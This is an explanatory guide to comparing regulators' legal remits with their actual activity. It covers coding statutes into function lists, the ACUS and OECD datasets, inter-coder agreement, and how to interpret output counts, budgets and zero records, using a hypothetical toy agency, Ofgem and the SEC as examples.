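# Comparing regulators' published remits with what they actually do

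## What a regulator's remit is, and how its work can differ

A regulator's remit is the published statement of what the body is for and what it must or may do. Its actual work can be quite different. Suppose a parliament creates a toy safety agency. By law the agency must inspect toy factories, and it may set safety standards, order recalls and fine manufacturers. Five years later it has produced several hundred inspection reports and a shelf of guidance leaflets for small toymakers, but it has set no standards, ordered no recalls and fined nobody. Someone who had read only the law would expect much more enforcement than the agency has done.

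Comparing a regulator's remit with its work means going through the two item by item and asking what accounts for the differences. This is easy to get wrong, mostly because people confuse several things that need separate names.

### The basic terms

"Mandate" means the same as "remit". A *function* is a distinct kind of work named in the remit. Inspecting factories is one function of the toy agency, and fining manufacturers is another. A *power* is a legal ability to make others do something or to penalize them. The agency needs a power to enter a factory against the owner's wishes but not to write a leaflet, so a body can have many functions and no powers. Lawyers and auditors therefore distinguish between the two terms. Humpherson, Banner and Langham (2004), in *Accountability in the regulatory State*, describe Britain's economic regulators, whose main job is to stop monopolies from abusing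 their position, as bodies to which Parliament has given "statutory functions, duties and powers".

Functions are also either *mandatory* or *permissive*. A body must carry out a mandatory function, which drafters usually mark with "shall" or "must". It may carry out a permissive function but is not required to. The toy agency would break the law if it never inspected a factory, but not if it never issued a fine.

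Some duties fit neither description well. Since 2017, some UK regulators have had a legal duty to "have regard" to promoting economic growth, as the National Audit Office describes in *Regulating for growth* (2026). A duty of this kind affects what a regulator must consider in its other work, so the regulator could comply in every decision for a decade and have no separate piece of work to show for it.

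The *activity record* is the dated evidence of what a body did: its outputs, spending, staff time and decisions. For the toy agency, that means the inspection reports, the leaflets, the payroll and the minutes of any meeting at which officials considered a recall and decided against it. A press release promising tougher inspections does not count, because it records an intention.

### Where remits are published

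Statute is the firmest source of a regulator's remit. The National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, explains in *An Overview of Regulation for the new Parliament 2023-24* (2024), a guide for members of Parliament, that UK regulators get their powers from legislation. It uses online safety as an example. The Online Safety Act and the legal instruments made under it set out duties for internet companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice, guidance and risk assessments, then monitors whether companies comply. If they do not, it can fine them, require changes, disrupt their business or pursue criminal sanctions. Ofcom can also make some secondary legislation under a different act, so a regulator may write part of the legislation itself.

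Ministers then add to what the legislature has written. In Britain, the department that sponsors a regulator can send it a "strategic steer", a statement of what the government expects. The National Audit Office says regulators take account of the steer while delivering their statutory duties, so the steer shifts their emphasis without changing the law. In the United States, a president can assign work to a federal agency by executive order, and a later president can cancel the order without a vote in Congress.

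The last documents are those an agency writes about itself, such as its strategy, annual plan and "About us" web page. These have the least legal force, but they are often the most specific and usually the most recent.

The layers can come to differ because they change at different speeds, so the result of a comparison can depend on which document it uses and the document's date. An agency can rewrite its web page in an afternoon, while an act of parliament may go decades without amendment. In *Regulatory institutions and practices* (2014), the report of a government-ordered inquiry that drew on 104 submissions and 113 meetings, the New Zealand Productivity Commission found that regulators there often had to work with outdated legislation. Someone who compares an agency's work this year with its statute alone may therefore be testing it against what legislators wanted twenty years ago.

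The text of a remit may also be too vague to test much against. *The Regulatory State* (Shipton, 2025), a policy brief from Melbourne Law School, lists twelve common flaws in regulatory systems. One near the top is that governing statutes rarely state a regulator's goals clearly, which Shipton says causes confusion inside the agency and conflicting expectations outside it. This is more a practitioner's judgement than a measurement, but it fits the New Zealand inquiry, which gave a chapter to unclear roles. Vagueness matters less for a list of functions than for a list of goals, because "inspect toy factories" is easier to check than "promote confidence in toys". Even so, [turning a real remit into a clean list](#) takes some care.

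### Regulators and technical institutes

There is no agreed definition of a regulator. In 2020 the UK Cabinet Office's list of public bodies included 58 with a regulatory function, not counting ministerial departments. In 2024 the Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 116 regulators that it thought Parliament should scrutinize. The National Audit Office reports both figures without choosing between them.

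The ability to compel is the most useful dividing line for comparing remits with work. A regulator can make firms do things they would rather not do. Its methods range from guidance and warning notices to fines and revoking licences, and even if it prefers the gentler ones, firms know that the heavier ones exist.

A technical institute usually has no such methods. It measures, tests, does research and publishes what it finds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is an example. Companies follow most of its standards because they find them useful, or because a regulator or customer insists. Most AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI systems, also belong in this group.

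The distinction affects how to interpret a record of little activity. If a regulator has never fined anyone, firms may still be behaving well because it could fine them. An institute without powers can't make that threat, and it often depends on companies to give it access. If it tested three products last year, the reason may be its budget, its priorities, or the refusal of twenty companies to send a sample.

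An enforcer and an institute can be hard to tell apart by their daily work. The toy agency has every power it needs to act as an enforcer, but apart from its right to enter factories, it behaves much like an institute.

### Pound and Wilson

The general question is more than a century old. "Law in Books and Law in Action", a 1910 article by the American jurist Roscoe Pound, opens with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn tunnelling under a cabin to free their friend Jim. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so the boys use knives until midnight and blister their hands. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. When Huck offers his own, Tom throws that away too and asks again. Huck understands and hands him a pickaxe, and Tom goes back to work without a word.

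Pound thought much the same thing happened in law. Courts kept the old rule in the books and did what was needed by other means. One of his harshest examples was police questioning. According to the textbooks, a prisoner had complete protection from judicial interrogation before trial. In practice, police and prosecutors questioned suspects at length and sometimes brutally. The poor and friendless were the ones who suffered, because a rich suspect had a lawyer who could make the police follow the rule.

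Pound blamed legal thinking that lagged behind the social ideas of the day, law-making that was too rigid, and defective administrative machinery. He also observed that legislators passed some laws only to please voters and never meant anyone to enforce them.

Later writers have cited Pound's article more for its title than for its contents, as Decoux notes in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation with a commentary. Pound wrote mostly about judges and juries rather than agencies, and many of his cases involve officials departing from a rule that bound them. An agency breaks no rule when it doesn't carry out a function that the law allows but doesn't require. Still, Pound's approach of reading the rule and then looking at what people do also applies to agencies.

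From the late 1960s sociologists of law produced many "gap studies", which documented mismatches between statutes and practice. By the 1980s critics were objecting that these scholars assumed the law had definite purposes and that they could identify them. The objection applies to remits as well. Records can show that an agency has fined nobody, but judging that it has failed to do what Parliament wanted requires a theory of what Parliament wanted, which a list of powers does not supply.

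In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) drew on studies of organizations as different as the military, the Forest Service, regulatory commissions and public schools to argue that each agency builds its own culture around its critical tasks. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an abridged chapter of the book, Wilson explains that a government agency cannot keep surplus revenue for its members, cannot hire, fire or buy as its managers see fit, and must serve goals that somebody else chose. Managers therefore focus on the legislatures, courts and interest groups that control these things, and have less reason than private managers to define what their staff should do, so other factors end up shaping the staff's tasks.

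Wilson's running example is a motor vehicle registry in Watertown, Massachusetts, which he compares with a nearby McDonald's. A registry manager who shortens the queues gains nothing from it and may draw customers from the Boston office. The legislature sees a cost now and a doubtful benefit later. In 1981 the registry lost about a quarter of its workforce while its workload was growing.

Wilson also used the registry as a counterexample to the popular belief that agencies are always seeking new functions. It could plausibly have offered to collect taxes and parking fines at the same counter, but it seemed content to provide one service. The registry is only one agency, and others surely do seek new functions, but its example is a reason not to assume that an agency will expand to fill its remit.

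Wilson was explaining how agencies behave and did not set out a method for checking them against their statutes. But Wilson's argument makes it hard to maintain that enacting a list of functions will more or less automatically produce a matching list of activities.

### Who makes the comparison, and the mistake they risk

Auditors have the most official reason to compare a regulator's remit with its work. The National Audit Office examines whether public bodies have spent money as Parliament intended. It does not question the government's policy objectives, so it can assess whether a regulator did its job well, but not whether the job was worth creating. Its next study of how regulators measure their own performance is due in summer 2027, according to its *Business and industry* work list.

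Legislators have the same interest but, by Shipton's account, rarely pursue it. Parliamentary committees tend to question regulators about current political issues, and seldom review a regulator's work as a whole to see whether it is keeping to its mandate. Academic researchers do some of this reviewing, usually because they want to explain why regulators' work differs from their remits.

People who design new agencies seldom write a remit from scratch. They usually borrow the wording from an agency that seems to work, and they have good reason to be careful with it. The ministers who commissioned the New Zealand Productivity Commission's inquiry named clarity of mandate, functions and duties among the things that might help or hinder a regulator in producing results. The National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021) advises settling such questions at the start, since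 correcting mistakes later can be costly and may require new legislation.

Designers typically make the mistake of treating a list of a regulator's powers as a description of its work. In Britain, for example, several sector regulators can enforce competition law in their own industries, alongside the Competition and Markets Authority, which is responsible for the competition regime as a whole. The National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to Regulation* (2017) lists five of them: the regulators for communications, civil aviation, rail and road, water, and gas and electricity. By 2026, eight regulators had such powers. Two of the eight used their enforcement powers under the Competition Act in the year to March 2026, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026).

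Someone designing a regulator based on one of these remits would be sensible to copy the competition powers along with the rest. But if they also hired a large team of competition lawyers, assuming the original agency must keep one busy, the team might have little to do that year. One year is thin evidence, and [a zero in the record can mean several things](#), but it still tells us more about how the powers are used than the statute alone could.

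Copying a remit can also leave things out. The toy agency's founding law doesn't mention its leaflets. They are *unlisted activity*, which is work that a body does but its published remit does not mention. Suppose the leaflets are the main reason that small toymakers stopped using toxic paint. A neighbouring country that copied the law word for word would get the recall power, which nobody had used, but not the leaflets. A familiar label can mislead too. Someone who knew Ofgem only as "the energy regulator" might not guess that it runs renewable heat incentives and other environmental and social schemes. The National Audit Office had to take out the cost of running these schemes when it added up what Ofgem spends on regulation.

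A gap between an agency's remit and its work is not necessarily a failure. The agency may have recalled no toys because none on the market was dangerous enough, because manufacturers withdrew bad toys as soon as an inspector objected, or because ministers refused to pay for the lawyers that a recall would need. Or the inspectors may have found lethal toys and ignored them. Only in the last case would most people say without hesitation that the agency had failed. It is just as unclear whether the leaflets are a sensible improvisation or take up hours that legislators intended for inspections.

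## Turning a published remit into a list of functions

Comparing a regulator's work with its remit requires a list of functions, which legislators rarely provide. They mix instructions with hopes, repeat themselves, and spread one regulator's tasks across several acts. Two careful readers of the same remit can produce lists of different lengths, and every later figure depends on which list is used. A fixed procedure for making the list still involves judgement, but it lets other people see where it was used.

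### From documents to rows

The person drawing up the list, usually called the coder, starts by collecting every document that sets the remit, because the founding act is rarely enough. *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin 2013) used the statutes of 321 US federal agencies and bureaus to measure how well their structure shields them from politicians. For consistency, Selin coded only each agency's main statute, and warned that this misses some relevant law. The Postal Service, for example, comes up in 32 titles of the US Code, the compilation of federal law, and Selin coded one of them. That limit is reasonable for a study of 321 agencies, but a coder studying one agency can search the whole US Code for its name.

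Next, the coder ranks the documents by legal force, from statutes down to the agency's descriptions of itself, and uses the ranking to resolve conflicts between them. If an act uses "may" and a minister's letter uses "must", the function is still permissive in law, and the coder adds a note about the letter.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has documents at most of these levels. Harker and Reader (2022), in *How statutory duties shape the decision making of an economic regulator*, interviewed 13 senior figures from energy regulation, most of them current or former leaders of the regulator. One explained that Ofgem can't ignore government guidance, but the guidance does not override its statutory duties. Ofgem gave the same rank to its "Regulatory Stances", an internal policy guide from 2016. Drafts have no rank. The government consulted on a new strategy statement for Ofgem in 2014 and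 had still not adopted it by 2022, so a coder who listed its contents for those years would be testing Ofgem against instructions it never formally received.

The coder also has to choose which version of the statute to use. According to Selin, Congress amended the Department of Energy's founding statute more than 40 times between 1977 and 2013, and the Department of Commerce's at least 61 times between 1903 and 2013. The original text is useful for studying what the founders intended, but a comparison with recent work requires the text as it stood during the period under study.

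Only then does the coder break the text into single functions. Suppose the toy agency's founding act reads as follows:

> The Agency shall inspect each registered toy factory at least once every three years. It may set safety standards for toys. Where it believes that a toy is likely to injure a child, it may order the manufacturer to recall the toy. It may fine a manufacturer who breaches a standard or ignores a recall order. In carrying out its functions, the Agency shall have regard to the needs of small manufacturers.

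The first four sentences give four rows.

| Function | Status | Target | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect factories | Mandatory | Registered toy factories | None | Every three years |
| Set safety standards | Permissive | Toys | None | None |
| Order recalls | Permissive | Manufacturers | Belief that a toy is likely to injure a child | None |
| Fine manufacturers | Permissive | Manufacturers | Breach of a standard, or an ignored recall order | None |

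Two activities get separate rows when the agency could do one without the other and they would leave different records. Inspecting and fining therefore get separate rows. "Set, review and revise standards" would be a single row, because a revised standard is another standard. Fining has two triggers here but is still one function.

Marking each row as mandatory or permissive mostly means finding "shall" and "may", but searching for the words alone will produce errors. Under the gas and electricity acts that Harker and Reader describe, Ofgem "shall" carry out its functions in the way it considers best calculated to further its principal objective, which is to protect consumers. This "shall" governs how Ofgem works and creates no new task. Checking whom a clause binds also helps, since Ofgem's general duties apply to the Secretary of State as well.

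The trigger column can change how a record is read. The toy agency can fine a manufacturer only for breaching a standard or ignoring a recall order. It has set no standards and ordered no recalls, so it has never had grounds to fine anyone. Counting the absence of fines as a third shortcoming would be a mistake.

The coder next merges duplicates, keeping one row for each function, citing the document with the most legal force, and listing the others beside it. Legislators repeat themselves surprisingly often. In 2008, for example, Parliament amended Ofgem's principal objective to cover future as well as existing consumers, although an act of 2000 had already defined consumers to include both.

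The last step is to separate functions from general aims. A workable test is whether the coder can name a record that would prove the agency had carried out the task, such as an inspection report for an inspection. No equivalent record exists for having regard to the needs of small manufacturers, so the last sentence of the toy act goes on a separate list of aims. That list is still worth keeping. Harker and Reader found that papers for Ofgem's board set out how a decision affects particular duties, and one interviewee called the principal objective a "lodestone" for the organization.

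Each row should include the exact wording and number of the clause it is based on. A second coder can then check the work, and researchers can trace the clause to what the agency did under it, as Yackee and Yackee did when they linked US statutes to agency rules.

### A classification for comparing bodies

The toy agency's four rows are enough for studying it alone, but to compare it with Ofgem, the coder needs categories that fit both. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin divide regulation into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. This division comes from control theory. To keep a room warm, a thermostat needs a target temperature, a reading of the actual temperature and a way to switch on the heating.

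These classes are broad, so it helps to divide each into finer categories. Most of the categories below come from a questionnaire on regulators by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Inspections, testing, recalls and advice were added for bodies outside the industries it covers.

| Class | Finer categories | Toy agency's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Industry standards; consumer standards; guidelines and codes of conduct; prices | Set safety standards |
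| Gathering information | Compulsory information requests; research; inspections; testing | Inspect factories |
| Changing behaviour | Licensing; approving contract terms; enforcing compliance; penalties; recalls; mediating disputes; deciding disputes; advice | Order recalls; fine manufacturers |

Some functions are hard to classify. Ofgem can grant licences, modify their conditions and enforce them. Modifying a condition sets a standard for the licence holder, while granting and enforcing are ways of changing behaviour. The safest rule is to classify the act the text describes and ignore any supposed motive. An institute that publishes test results may hope to embarrass a company into fixing its product, but if the institute's remit mentions only testing and publishing, the coder should file the function under gathering information. Advising ministers and running subsidy schemes need an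 "other" category. If a large share of a body's functions fall into that category, the classification is a poor fit for that body.

### Two datasets that code remits

Researchers have already coded many agencies, and their data can help with this work, though less than the descriptions of the data suggest.

Jennifer Selin and David Lewis wrote the *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* (Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, 2012) for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies operate. The accompanying data cover 55 statutory characteristics of 106 bodies: 10 in the Executive Office of the President, 15 executive departments and 81 independent agencies. They record where each body sits in government, whether a commission leads it, whether its leaders serve fixed terms, whether it can raise its own funds or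 go to court independently, and who oversees it. The second edition (ACUS, 2018) added bureaus within agencies.

The *Sourcebook* is mainly about who controls an agency. The contents page of ACUS's second edition has headings for removing officials, budget review and control over litigation, but none for inspecting, testing or setting standards. A coder using the *Sourcebook* would learn a lot about who can dismiss the head of the toy agency but very little about whether the agency inspects factories. Its documentation is the part most worth copying. The codebook for ACUS's first edition has a 238-page appendix of statutory citations and wording, so anyone who doubts an entry can look up the clause.

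Reusing such data also requires care with zeros. In Selin's related dataset of 321 agencies and bureaus, a bureau whose structure appears only in regulations has a zero for every statutory characteristic. The zero means that the statute doesn't mention the feature, and the bureau may well have it anyway. Selin added a separate marker for these bureaus, which a user could overlook.

The OECD's Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators come closer to a list of functions. *Regulatory Management Practices in OECD Countries* (Koske, Naru and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2013 version, which covers electricity, gas, telecommunications, rail, airports and ports in 33 countries. It has components for independence, accountability and "scope of action", the range of things a regulator does. Of the 13 questions on scope of action, one is about the regulator's legal status, another is about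 whether it can compel firms to hand over information, and the other eleven are about particular activities, such as issuing licences, setting prices and mediating disputes.

For most of the activities, a regulator gets 0 if it carries out the activity independently, 3 if it does so with another body, and 6 if it doesn't do it at all. The score is the average over all 13 questions, and lower counts as better. For example, an independent regulator that can compel information, handles seven of the activities alone, shares two and lacks two would total 2 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 18 and score 18/13, or about 1.4. A reader can't tell from the score which two activities are missing. Two regulators could both score 1.4 even if one lacked licensing and price-setting and the other lacked everything to do with disputes. A coder should therefore use the answers to the individual questions rather than the scores.

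Even the coded answers can mislead. On penalties, a regulator scores 0 whether it can impose them itself or a court imposes them, so a regulator with no power to fine can get the same score as one that regularly fines firms.

The larger limitation of the 2013 indicators is that they describe the law rather than what regulators do. Koske and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of South Africa's ports regulator, which holds public consultations without being legally required to. Elsewhere they write, less carefully, that 84% of regulators mediate in disputes, when the figure is the share with a mandate to do so. Anyone who used it as evidence of what regulators do would be comparing one remit with another. The questions also don't separate functions a regulator must perform from those it may perform, and they leave out functions such as inspecting factories or educating the public.

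*The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer round, covering 149 regulators in 42 countries. It includes water but no longer covers ports. Differences between the rounds may not reflect changes in remits, because the OECD notes that the scope and content of the questionnaire changed between 2013 and 2018. For example, in the 2013 data, most regulators could issue industry standards on their own, and enforcing compliance was one of the least common functions. A later OECD summary reports nearly the opposite, with only a minority independently issuing industry and consumer standards and many enforcing them. Legislatures may have rewritten a lot of remits in the meantime, but different questions and a different set of regulators seem at least as likely to explain the change.

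Data on independence also cannot replace data on functions. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, examined 175 agencies worldwide and found that the scope of an agency's competences was unrelated to its formal independence. This is a reason to be wary of the OECD's overall indicator for each sector, which averages scope of action with independence and accountability.

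### Checking that two coders agree

The usual safeguard against one coder's quirks is to have a second person code the same clauses without seeing the first person's answers. Simply counting how often they agree gives too flattering a result, because two people who labelled clauses at random would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

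kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 50 clauses states a function. They both say "function" for 25 and "not a function" for 15. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying "function" for five.

| | Coder B: function | Coder B: not a function | Total |
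|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: function** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Coder A: not a function** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 40 of 50 clauses, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder labels 60% of the clauses "function". If they labelled clauses at random at that rate, both would choose "function" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the clauses and "not a function" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58.

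People often call a kappa like this moderate, but it matters more how much the ten disputed clauses could change the result. A list of only the clauses that both coders accepted has 25 functions, while a list of every clause that either accepted has 35. If the agency carried out 20 functions, all of them among the 25, it carried out 80% of the short list and 57% of the long one. A sensible next step is for the coders to discuss the ten clauses, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and test it on new text. They should still report the original kappa, because agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the rule was.

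Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most clauses. Suppose the coders had both said "function" for 40 clauses, never both said "not a function", and again split the other 10 evenly. They would still agree on 80% of clauses, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to about −0.11. This can easily happen if the coders are given only the chapter of an act headed "Functions", where almost every clause is one, so the sample should include other chapters too. The coders also need to work from the same division of the text into clauses, because kappa doesn't measure disagreements about where one function ends and another begins. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the coding is right, since both coders may be following the same bad rule.

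For its 2013 data, the OECD instead had governments fill in the questionnaire themselves, then checked the answers with officials in at least three rounds. This probably catches mistakes about the law that two outsiders would both miss. But it leaves the interpretation of an unclear mandate largely to the government that wrote it.

### Where coding breaks down

Sometimes a duty has no single correct reading. Britain's telecommunications regulator once had a duty concerning "reasonable demand", which mobile phone companies argued in court meant maximizing economic efficiency. In 2003 the judge refused to give the phrase any single meaning. Harker and Reader cite the case to show how much discretion courts give economic regulators, generally accepting their interpretation of a duty unless it is irrational. Ofgem's own staff have struggled too. One interviewee recalled needing barristers to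 work out whether the duty to promote energy efficiency could require spending that made no economic sense, and the barristers concluded that it could not. Coders are unlikely to settle such questions from the text alone, so they should mark these clauses as unclear and run the comparison both with and without them.

Duties can also conflict. Energy regulators are supposed to pursue secure supplies, a cleaner environment and affordable bills, and progress on one can hinder another. According to one interviewee, Ofgem told ministers in the 2000s that consumers mainly wanted low prices, so paying for expensive renewables clashed with its obligations. Successive energy acts then gave more weight to the environment. Ofgem was given a sustainable development duty in 2004, and Parliament raised the duty's rank in 2008, but several interviewees complained that new environmental duties came without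 matching powers. If a coder turns "contribute to sustainable development" into a function, the list will include something Ofgem had limited means to do. The duty belongs with the aims, along with a note of its rank.

When legislators revise a remit during the period under study, each row needs a start date and, if necessary, an end date. In 2018 Parliament required Ofgem to cap the most expensive default household energy tariffs, which Ofgem's chief executive had said the regulator could not do without new legislation. A comparison covering 2015 to 2020 shouldn't count the missing cap against Ofgem in the earlier years. The cap appears as a new function only if the categories are narrow enough. Ofgem already controlled some prices, so a coder with a single row for "set prices" would see no change.

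New wording may also make little difference to a regulator's work. In 2010 Parliament told Ofgem to consider other ways of protecting consumers before relying on competition. The Competition and Markets Authority later concluded that this had confused Ofgem and contributed to bad decisions. But most of the interviewees who discussed the change thought it had mattered little, and one described it as an extra procedural step. Neither account is impartial, because the interviewees were mostly insiders and, as Harker and Reader point out, Ofgem, whose concerns had prompted the criticism, had an interest in blaming the duty for unpopular policies. The coder should log the amendment without assuming that Ofgem's behaviour changed on the same day.

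Splitting functions too finely is probably the easiest way to distort a comparison, because it looks thorough. The toy agency carries out one of its four functions, inspections, which is 25%. If a coder splits inspections into three functions, for factories that make wooden, plastic and electric toys, the agency carries out three of six functions, or 50%, without doing any more inspections.

The way a law is drafted can also change the number of functions on the list. Before Mexico's energy reforms, according to Koske and colleagues, one act gave the country's energy regulator 20 powers over hydrocarbons and electricity, and a renewable energy act gave it 7 more. The new electricity act of 2014 alone provided 52. The regulator did gain authority, but its powers included regulating tariffs for transmission, distribution and retail operation, which could count as one power or three. The same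 caution applies to one list of seventeen tasks for the US government's center for AI testing and standards. A coder can reduce the problem by deciding how to split functions before looking at any activity, and by recalculating the result with the finer rows merged.

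## Measuring what a regulator actually does

Once a regulator's functions have been listed, the next step is to find out which of them it carries out, and how much. Different kinds of evidence can easily conflict. Suppose the toy agency spends a year preparing to recall a toy with toxic paint, and the manufacturer quietly changes the paint before the order goes out. Four accurate sources would then give different pictures of the agency's work. Its published record contains no recall, and its budget looks the same as in any other year, but its lawyers' timesheets show 900 hours of recall work, and the inspector who started the case calls it the best thing the agency ever did.

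### Outputs

Outputs are the products of an agency's work, such as rules, inspections, penalties and reports. They are the best place to start, because agencies usually date and publish them, and most match a row on the list of functions. But a count of outputs leaves out work that ended without a product. A ten-minute visit also counts as much as a two-week investigation, and an agency can inflate the count without reporting anything false.

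The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, publishes annual totals of its enforcement actions. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) checked the totals for 2000 to 2014. One problem was that they included "follow-on" actions. If the SEC wins a case against a broker and then opens another proceeding to bar the same broker from the industry, its total rises by two, although it has caught one wrongdoer. The Intercept (2015) reported that Velikonja reviewed 9,679 actions and found the same practices year after year, under presidents of both parties. Almost 60% of the cases against broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, involved double counting, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions*.

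Relabelling can have a similar effect. In 2014, when the SEC was publicizing its work on accounting fraud, it put five cases over companies' failure to file periodic reports into an accounting category. It would previously have called them "delinquent filing" cases. Partly as a result, it reported a rise in accounting cases. The timing of cases is also worth checking. The SEC usually brings about 60% of them in the second half of its financial year. Velikonja showed in NYU's *Behind the Annual SEC Enforcement Report* that almost all the difference between the halves in 2017 came from follow-on and delinquent-filing cases. These are presumably among the quicker cases to bring when the annual total looks low.

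Using better measures, Velikonja found that core enforcement had been steady since 2002 but had shifted towards violations that are easier to prosecute, according to the abstract on JD Supra. Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reported that the SEC's enforcement director disagreed with several of the study's observations. But the agency later changed its reporting to remove the double and triple counting, according to OffshoreAlert's *SEC Performance Review*. A coder can avoid many of these problems by counting wrongdoers or incidents instead of filings, and by reading a sample of cases from each category.

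### Budgets, staff and time

Budgets and staff numbers are inputs. They show what an agency could do and, if its accounts divide spending by function, its priorities, but not what the money achieved. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, relied on inputs but were frank about their limits. A well-staffed regulator may be full of cronies with little to do, while a small one that chooses its cases well may deter much wrongdoing. Britain and the United States devoted similar resources to securities regulation, but US regulators imposed more public sanctions, while British regulators concentrated on other kinds of supervision.

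An agency can make its inputs look better by reporting authorized posts when many are vacant, or by charging shared overheads to whichever function is popular with ministers. Moving work to contractors lowers its reported headcount. Even honest figures often cover several functions. Many countries have a single regulator for banks, insurers and stock markets. When its accounts gave no breakdown, Jackson and Roe estimated the stock-market share from the median split elsewhere. When they tested this method on regulators that did publish a breakdown, the estimate was close in about a third of cases, too low in another third and too high in the rest.

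Staff time is more direct evidence, because it includes work that produced nothing to publish. The 900 hours on the toxic paint would appear here and nowhere else in the agency's statistics. Hours don't show whether the work was any good, and they are only as detailed as the timesheet codes. If "enforcement" is one code, nobody can separate recalls from fines. Staff may fill in timesheets late and from memory, and a manager who has promised to spend 30% of staff time on inspections can encourage entries that add up to 30%. Few agencies publish these records, but some have to keep them carefully. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, charges reactor operators by the hour for licensing reviews and inspections.

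### Accounts from auditors, requests and interviews

Auditors can often see files that an agency would never publish, and they can check its totals against the underlying cases. Their main weakness is coverage, because an auditor may examine one function closely and not return to it for a decade. The agency also usually sees a draft of the audit and can argue for gentler wording.

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask for an agency's records. In the UK, a public body normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse if the search would cost too much or if an exemption applies, such as for commercial interests. The law covers only recorded information, so a request won't uncover a phone call that nobody noted. Narrow questions tend to work better than broad ones. An agency can briefly answer "How many recall orders did the agency draft between 2020 and 2025?", but it may refuse a request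 for all correspondence about recalls because of the cost. Officials who dislike such requests can write less down or interpret the questions as narrowly as possible.

Interviews are often the only way to learn about informal work, such as a conversation that persuaded a manufacturer to change its paint. They can also explain why officials chose one course over another, as Harker and Reader's interviews did for Ofgem. But people forget, and those who agree to talk may be unusually proud of the agency or angry with it. Interviewing both firms and officials helps, since they seldom have the same reasons to exaggerate. A dated document should normally outweigh a recollection as evidence of whether an agency used a function.

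### Denominators

The number of inspections should be compared with the number of sites an agency regulates. An agency that makes 100 inspections a year could visit each of 200 factories every two years, but would need 2,000 years to visit each of 200,000. A coder should also count distinct sites, because some visits may be repeats. If the 100 inspections were five visits each to the same 20 factories, the agency reached only 10% of the 200 that year.

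The right denominator depends on the function. For inspections it is usually the number of sites, perhaps with more weight on dangerous ones. For fines it is the number of breaches, since ten fines would be strict enforcement if there were 12 breaches but close to none if there were 5,000. However, the only breaches with a reliable count are often those the agency detected, so it could raise its rate of fines per breach by searching less thoroughly.

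How well resourced a regulator looks beside those of other countries can depend on whether its resources are divided by population or by GDP. In Jackson and Roe's data, which are mostly for 2005, Kenya's securities regulator had 0.9 staff per million people and the US regulator had 24. But Kenya's regulator had a budget of about $88,000 for every billion dollars of GDP, slightly more than the US figure of $83,000. Kenya's regulator looks much smaller relative to population because the country had a large population for its income. Luxembourg had 315 staff per million people, largely because it is a small country with a very large financial industry, so its population is a poor guide to how much there is to regulate.

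### Four ways to read a zero

A count of zero is the hardest to interpret. The toy agency has ordered no recalls in five years, so recalls are an *unrecorded function*, meaning a function in the remit for which a search finds no activity in the period studied, whatever the reason. A zero count has four common explanations, and each needs a different test.

The simplest explanation for a regulator's inaction is that no occasion to act arose. To test this, a coder needs records that the agency doesn't control. For a toy regulator, these could include hospital data on injuries, complaints to consumer groups and recalls of the same toys abroad. The agency's own files are not enough, because if its inspectors never test paint, the files won't show whether it contains lead. If the agency is new, even a fairly common kind of occasion may not have come up yet.

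Alternatively, the threat of a recall may have been enough. If so, there should be evidence, such as letters from inspectors that mention the recall power, followed soon afterwards by withdrawals. There should also be some monitoring, because a threat is weak if nobody is likely to notice the offence. A stronger test is to compare firms that the power covers with similar firms that it doesn't, or the same firms before and after the power took effect.

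Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, found evidence that the SEC deterred violations, using data from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. When the SEC's resources grew, it conducted more investigations but brought fewer enforcement cases, which they interpret as a sign that firms were complying better. Counting only the cases would have made the SEC look less active as its resources grew.

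Confidential use is a third possibility. Jackson and Roe point out that regulators in Britain and Japan relied heavily on informal discussion and guidance, which formal statistics miss. An agency that cannot discuss individual cases may still be willing to say how many it had, so the coder should ask for totals without names. Auditors may also have seen the files, and listed companies sometimes have to disclose a serious dispute with a regulator. If the agency won't confirm even a total, the coder should enter "unknown".

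Finally, the function may be *dormant*, meaning the agency had occasion to use it but didn't. The test is mainly to rule out the other explanations, but there can also be positive evidence. Minutes may show that officials considered a recall and decided against it, or the agency may have no recall procedure and nobody trained to run one. Dormant powers are not rare. Jackson and Roe cite earlier work by Jackson showing that many securities regulators with the power to refer cases to criminal prosecutors do not use it.

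A single zero can have several of these causes. Suppose hospital records identify six toys that injured children during the five years. Manufacturers withdrew four within weeks of a letter from an inspector, the agency refuses to discuss the fifth, and the sixth stayed on sale for two years with no response. The sixth toy is enough to make the recall power dormant by the definition above, but the coder should report all six cases along with that label, because four of them appear to be successes.

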